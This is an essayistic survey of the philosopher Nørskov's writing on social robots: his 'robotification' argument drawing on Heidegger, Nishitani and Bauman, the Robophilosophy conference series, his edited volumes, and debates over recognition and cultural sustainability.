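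Heidegger held that modern technology is fundamentally a way of seeing everything as stock to order and use. A river becomes a source of hydroelectric power, and people become human resources. On this view, even a careful, well-meaning engineer can spread this way of seeing, because it does not come from any particular machine. Nishitani, a Kyoto School philosopher who had studied under Heidegger, saw a reversal in the human mastery of nature. People build machines by obeying natural laws, and then their own lives and work grow mechanical as they adapt to what they have built. He thought this exposed a nihilism, a loss of any ground for meaning, that modern people preferred not to face.

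Bauman contributes a social mechanism to the argument. According to Arab Center Washington DC's *Modernity and the Mechanisms of Moral Neutralisation*, he began *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989) by rejecting the common idea that the genocide interrupted modernity. He thought modern society itself contained the elements that produced the genocide, including a way of organising work that divides an action into technical steps and keeps most of the people involved away from its victims. Each person can then do a job well without feeling responsible for the result. Nørskov's "ethical cleansing" is an obvious play on "ethnic cleansing", and suggests that ethics itself disappears.

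Nørskov's abstract does not explain how he gets from these three thinkers to his conclusion, but the example of a care home shows how their ideas could fit together. A carer who lifts a frail resident sees her wince. If a robot does the lifting, an engineer sets the pressure of its grip, a manager compares the cost with last year's, and the carer checks that the task is complete. All three may work conscientiously, and the lift may even be gentler than before, but none of them is there to see the resident wince, and the home has begun to treat her as a series of tasks. If the same thing happened in schools, hospitals and private homes, moral life could weaken without anyone choosing it.

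Prescott and Robillard (2020) are more hopeful about robots. In *Are friends electric?*, they see growing evidence that cooperative and emotionally aligned social robots could benefit users at every stage of life, though they acknowledge the continuing controversy over possible harms. A robot might also take over the lifting so that the carer has time to sit and talk. That depends largely on whether the manager uses the saved hours for conversation or cuts them from the rota. The robot itself does not determine this, which is a difficulty for any argument that starts from the nature of technology.

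Another response is to build ethics into the design of robots, as Nørskov's colleagues tried to do in INSOR. De Pagter (2023) examines such "integrative" approaches and observes that the usual rhetoric about robotics stresses how new and unknown it is, although people have imagined robots for a long time. Nørskov uses this rhetoric too. His 2022 paper opens with the claim that only our intellectual limitations and the laws of physics seem to set hard limits to robotics research, and the PhilPeople description of his earlier collection begins similarly. Cost, regulation and users' unwillingness also limit robots, as he knew from his group's trouble recruiting people to have lunch with one.

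Still, integrative design does not fully address his concern, because designers can assess one application at a time and find each acceptable, while the harm he has in mind would come from all of them together. Evidence about this combined effect is hard to get, but researchers could compare care homes that use many robots with similar homes that use few, and test whether the staff differ in how readily they notice distress. Without such studies, it is hard to tell from his argument how large the risk is.

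Nørskov also sees hope in robotics, which might force people to reassess their position and solve problems that they "seem unable to tackle without facing existential crises". This fits his sources, since Nishitani believed that people could overcome nihilism only by going through it, and Heidegger thought that the danger in technology might also awaken people to it. Thomson (2025) extends Heidegger's question from the atomic age to today's technologies in *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI*.

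If Bauman's mechanism is right, Nørskov's hope is hard to reconcile with the danger. A crisis makes people act because they feel that something is wrong, but moral neutralisation removes that feeling. The care home staff would have to notice what they had lost after the robots had removed their need to be attentive. His hope therefore seems more plausible for sudden shocks, such as mass unemployment or a fatal accident, than for a gradual loss of moral attention.

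He has since published little that shows how he applies these ideas to newer AI systems. PhilPeople lists nothing by him specifically about AI after 2022, only a co-edited volume on social robots and cultural sustainability, dated 2026.

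## What did he build through conferences and edited books?

Nørskov helped start the Robophilosophy conferences, co-edited the proceedings of the first four, and edited several other collections on social robots. He did most of this work with Seibt and Hakli, and did less of it after 2020.

### The first four conferences

The series began in Aarhus in August 2014 with a grant from the Velux Foundation. The organisers mainly wanted to convince roboticists that they needed the humanities. The subject had been named only a year earlier, but the conference attracted prominent speakers. The nine plenary lecturers in dblp's bibliographic listing, *Robophilosophy 2014*, include Ishiguro, the philosopher of information Luciano Floridi, and David Gunkel, who spoke on robot rights. Nørskov helped organise the event, gave a paper on human self-realisation, and edited the proceedings with Seibt and Hakli.

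In those proceedings, *Sociable Robots and the Future of Social Relations* (Seibt, Hakli and Nørskov, 2014), several contributors asked whether a robot's social behaviour is genuine or only simulated. The philosopher Mark Bickhard pointed out that simulating a running program amounts to running it, so a good enough simulation of sociality might be sociality. He thought it could still fall short, especially in how social beings develop over time. Seibt answered that there are five kinds of simulation, including replicating a function, imitating and merely approximating, and that people debating the ethics need to know which kind a robot achieves.

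Tom Ziemke and Serge Thill argued that present-day robots have no body in the sense that matters for human-like thought. They observed that most researchers still treat the robot's body as an interface for a computer program. This objection poses a problem for anyone who hopes that an autonomous robot will understand people, but it doesn't apply to the Telenoid, because a human operator does the thinking.

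The second conference took place in Aarhus in October 2016, jointly with TRANSOR, a research network for social robotics. With 13 plenaries and 74 other talks, it was the largest humanities conference on the subject at the time. Nørskov was again an organiser, and he edited the proceedings, *What Social Robots Can and Should Do* (2016), with Seibt and S. Schack Andersen.

The editors distinguished two meanings of "what robots can do". The phrase can refer to a machine's capacities, such as recognising a face, or to the kinds of interaction that arise when people bring the machine into their lives. They preferred to study the interactions, arguing that one can only classify an object correctly or incorrectly, but can also ask whether an interaction is worth promoting. This contrast is too sharp, since people also ask whether objects such as landmines should exist. But studying interactions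 does lead sooner to ethical questions, such as whether a robot should greet a lonely patient every morning.

The series moved to Vienna for its third conference, in February 2018. The University of Vienna lists Mark Coeckelbergh, Janina Loh and Michael Funk as the main organisers. Nørskov gave a talk, introduced the workshop on robots in Japan, and was the last-named of the five editors of the proceedings, *Envisioning Robots in Society* (2018). In the preface, the editors counted close to 100 presentations and about 250 researchers. They had turned their focus to politics and economics, and the papers covered the future of work, responsibility, and the moral status of artificial agents.

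Aarhus University lists Nørskov and Seibt as the organisers of the 2020 conference. When the pandemic began, they decided to hold it online rather than postpone it, partly because an unusually large number of younger researchers had submitted work and needed somewhere to publish it. Speakers recorded short talks, participants commented on them over ten days, and the comments were discussed in live sessions. According to the preface to the 2020 proceedings, which Nørskov edited with Seibt and O. S. Quick, close to 400 researchers from 29 countries took part, compared with 150 to 250 at earlier conferences. The online format and a special advertising effort probably explain much of the increase, since attendance fell back to around 200 at the next conference.

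The organisers had asked humanities researchers to make proposals instead of criticising what roboticists left out. In one proposal, Seibt and her colleagues introduced the word "sociomorphing" for perceiving real social capacities that are not human. They argued that people sometimes do this when they treat a robot socially, although researchers commonly assume that such people are anthropomorphising, or projecting imaginary human capacities onto the robot. Another paper in the same volume took nearly the opposite view to Seibt's group, using the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe to explain how people can attribute emotions to a robot while believing that it has none.

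### The conferences since 2020

Hakli, Pekka Mäkelä and their research group at the University of Helsinki were the main organisers in 2022. The theme was what happens to institutions such as courts, schools and hospitals when robots take on roles that carry rights and responsibilities. ISPR's *Call* for papers lists Seibt and Nørskov as organisers of the series and co-organisers of that year's event. Nørskov also served on the programme committee. Hakli, Mäkelä and Seibt, but not Nørskov, edited the proceedings, and they reported around 100 presentations.

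The conference returned to Aarhus in August 2024 to consider what generative AI would mean for social robots. Seibt, Fazekas and Quick edited the proceedings, *Social Robots with AI*, without Nørskov. The volume contains 8 plenary abstracts, 55 papers and 10 workshops. A participant's account on the blog *Robophilosophy* (2026) describes a standing ovation at the close for Seibt, "the brains behind Robophilosophy". The seventh conference took place in Dublin in August 2026 and added ecology and climate to the usual subjects. The series no longer depends on Nørskov as an editor, and has now run for twelve years in four countries.

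### Is robot ethics enough?

The founders justified a separate field by arguing that robot ethics alone was not enough, partly because ethicists got involved too late. In the 2016 proceedings, Seibt complained that ethicists consider what robots should do only after researchers in human–robot interaction have found out what robots can do. Her INSOR project included researchers who study values from the start.

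This was not entirely fair to the ethicists. The Foundation for Responsible Robotics, which promotes attention to values in design, used the 2016 conference itself as a platform. Aimee van Wynsberghe and Noel Sharkey, two leading figures in that movement, later edited a journal issue on the subject and introduced it in *Special issue on Responsible Robotics* (2020). If ethicists also work with designers from the beginning, early involvement does not distinguish robophilosophy.

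The founders' stronger argument is that ethicists have to describe an interaction before they can judge it, and the description may be in dispute. Critics say that social robots draw people into inauthentic relationships, because they assume the person is only pretending. If Seibt is right that nobody can merely pretend to greet a robot, these critics need a different reason for calling the relationship inauthentic.

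Van Wynsberghe's 2020 plenary is a useful test of this argument. She drew on care ethics, which puts relationships and mutual dependence at the centre of morality, to argue that a robot's apparent responsiveness can deceive people into thinking the robot deserves something in return. She also warned that robots could divert resources from human care workers and make people less motivated to give those workers anything back.

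The charge of deception depends on the kind of analysis that the founders recommend. The man in Jutland who was polite to the Telenoid called it a robot, so he does not seem to have been deceived about what it was. The warning about resources holds without that analysis, because a local council that spends its care budget on robots has less left for staff whichever account of social interaction is correct. Ethicists can therefore reach some of the most important conclusions without settling what sociality is, although they may need help with others.

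Proponents of "critical robotics research" raise a different challenge by questioning whether robots have to spread at all. Serholt, Ljungblad and Ní Bhroin (2021), in *Introduction*, observe that engineers, politicians and companies usually talk as if the spread of robots were inevitable. Seibt's case for robophilosophy is open to this criticism because it begins with forecasts of explosive growth in the robot market. She and her colleagues can reply that they allow for refusal, since the editors gave the field's core question in the 2020 preface as "Which applications of social robotics (if any) could we rationally want?"

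However, the same editors preferred that philosophers work with developers, which makes it harder for them to conclude that nobody should build a given robot. They described an "edification strategy", in which philosophers criticise technology before the general public, and an "optimistic-subversive strategy", in which they join development projects and change the products from within. The editors thought both were probably necessary but hoped future conferences would strengthen the subversive one. Nørskov co-edited the volume, yet his paper on robotification two years later was cultural criticism of the kind the editors wanted to move beyond.

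### Books from the first conference

The 2014 conference also supplied most of the authors for Nørskov's own collection, *Social Robots: Boundaries, Potential, Challenges*, dated 2016. The book has twelve chapters in three parts of four. Nine chapters have at least one author who had appeared in the 2014 proceedings, and Glenda Shaw-Garlock's chapter on gender codes in robot design has the same title as her conference paper.

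The part on boundaries covers what robots might be unable to share with people, with chapters on understanding, empathy, morality and love. In the part on potential, John Sullins asks whether it is too soon to set up ethics boards for robotics and AI research, and Gunhild Borggreen writes about lying and performance in a play with robot actors. The part on challenges includes Matthew Gladden's chapter on robots that have no single location but may still be moral and legal actors.

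Sullins asks whether it is too soon for ethics boards. A board can review a project that has a laboratory and a responsible researcher, but it would have trouble with the kind of machine Gladden discusses, which is spread over many networked devices and several owners. For such machines, what a board could supervise would matter more than whether it comes too soon.

The division into parts is fairly loose. Nørskov's own chapter on technological dangers is in "Potential", and Hironori Matsuzaki's chapter on the borders of the social world is in "Challenges" rather than "Boundaries". This matters little, since readers will mostly consult the book by chapter, but it suggests that Nørskov was arranging finished work rather than commissioning chapters for a three-part argument.

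Migle Laukyte (2017) reviewed the collection in *NanoEthics*, a journal on the ethics of emerging technologies. She had given a paper in Aarhus in 2014 on how to treat artificial agents according to their capacities. She knew the subject well, but she also belonged to the same small research community, so her review is weak evidence of outside interest.

The handbook *Robophilosophy* appeared about nine years later than Seibt had first expected. Nørskov is its third editor, after Seibt and Hakli, who wrote the opening chapter without him. He wrote none of the first twelve of the book's fifteen chapters.

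Gunkel, Coeckelbergh, Sullins and the roboticist Illah Nourbakhsh, who wrote several of those chapters, had all given plenaries when the series began in 2014. Nourbakhsh's chapter has the same title as his plenary. A chapter on OASIS, the framework that includes the idea of sociomorphing, is based on more recent work. As an introduction to the field, the book gives a lot of space to the field's founding generation.

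### Robots and recognition

Nørskov edited an issue of the journal *Philosophy & Technology* with Sladjana Nørskov. In the call for papers, which ISPR (2018) circulated, they defined recognition as acknowledging the other party, whether an individual or a group, human or robot. They regarded recognition as essential to human flourishing and asked what it would mean for a robot to recognise somebody or fail to do so. They also asked how a business made up of people and robots would function, a question close to Sladjana Nørskov's research on organisations. Their introduction, *Social Robots and Recognition* (2020), opened the published issue.

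Brinck and Balkenius (2018) defend a "deflationary" account of recognition in *Mutual Recognition in Human-Robot Interaction*, published in the same journal. They too define recognition as acknowledging the other as an individual, but they concentrate on how it shows in behaviour. People who work together constantly adjust to each other, and a robot that did the same would be a partner rather than a tool. On this account, engineers can start building recognition into robots without first giving them consciousness.

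The Nørskovs had asked in their call whether simulating recognition is enough to make people feel recognised. It may well be, but people want more than the feeling. A care home resident is pleased when a new nurse remembers her name partly because the nurse might not have made the effort. A robot that retrieves the name from a database has identified her correctly, and she may enjoy the greeting, but it has made no effort for her. The deflationary account seems adequate for two parties carrying a table together, but it is less convincing for the kind of recognition that the Nørskovs considered essential to flourishing.

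### Cultural sustainability

The 2020 conference took its title from "cultural sustainability", the capacity of a culture's practices and values to last through change. The editors of the proceedings applied the idea to the practices in which members of a community experience values such as justice, dignity, privacy and friendship. A robot could be safe, popular and profitable and still damage one of these practices. In their view, no one could deduce what is culturally sustainable from fixed premises, so researchers, engineers and users would have to work it out together while developing the robots.

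Nørskov returned to the subject in *Social Robots and Cultural Sustainability* (Hakli, Nyholm and colleagues, 2026), which he edited with Hakli, the philosopher Sven Nyholm and Sladjana Nørskov. Its introduction has the same title as the 2020 conference, with a question mark added. Hakli, Nyholm and Nørskov (2026) begin there by noting that earlier technologies have brought benefits but have also had unintended side effects that endangered human cultures and present ways of living.

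In his chapter, Nyholm doubts that social robots can be culturally sustainable. He argues that they are socially disruptive, and that the disruption grows the more human they look. People have one set of norms for using technology and another for dealing with each other, and a humanlike robot fits neither. In his view, society must either extend the norms for dealing with people to robots or develop a separate set for them. To support this, he compares Gunkel with the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and finds that both their positions imply disruption, though the two are usually seen as opponents.

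Nyholm's argument is a serious problem for anyone who thinks a sustainable robot would leave a culture unchanged, but less so if sustaining a culture means keeping its values while its practices change. The residents in Jutland extended ordinary table manners to the Telenoid within minutes, and nothing suggests they became less polite to the staff. A few lunches with a robot that spoke in a therapist's voice cannot show what would happen over decades, but they show that extending a norm need not destroy it. His argument also has a practical use, because if disruption increases with human likeness, designers can reduce it by making robots look less human.

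Applying the concept is also difficult because someone must decide what counts as the culture. *What is 'culture' in cultural robotics?*, a chapter that Palgrave Macmillan accepted in 2024 for the volume *Culturally Sustainable Robotics*, offers a framework for turning a definition of culture into terms that robot designers can use, and allows different definitions for different contexts. This flexibility is sensible because a hospital ward and a nation are not cultures in the same sense, but it also lets developers choose whichever definition suits their product. For instance, a company could define a care home's culture by its written procedures and find that its robot disturbs nothing, even though the residents miss the chat that used to come with their morning coffee.
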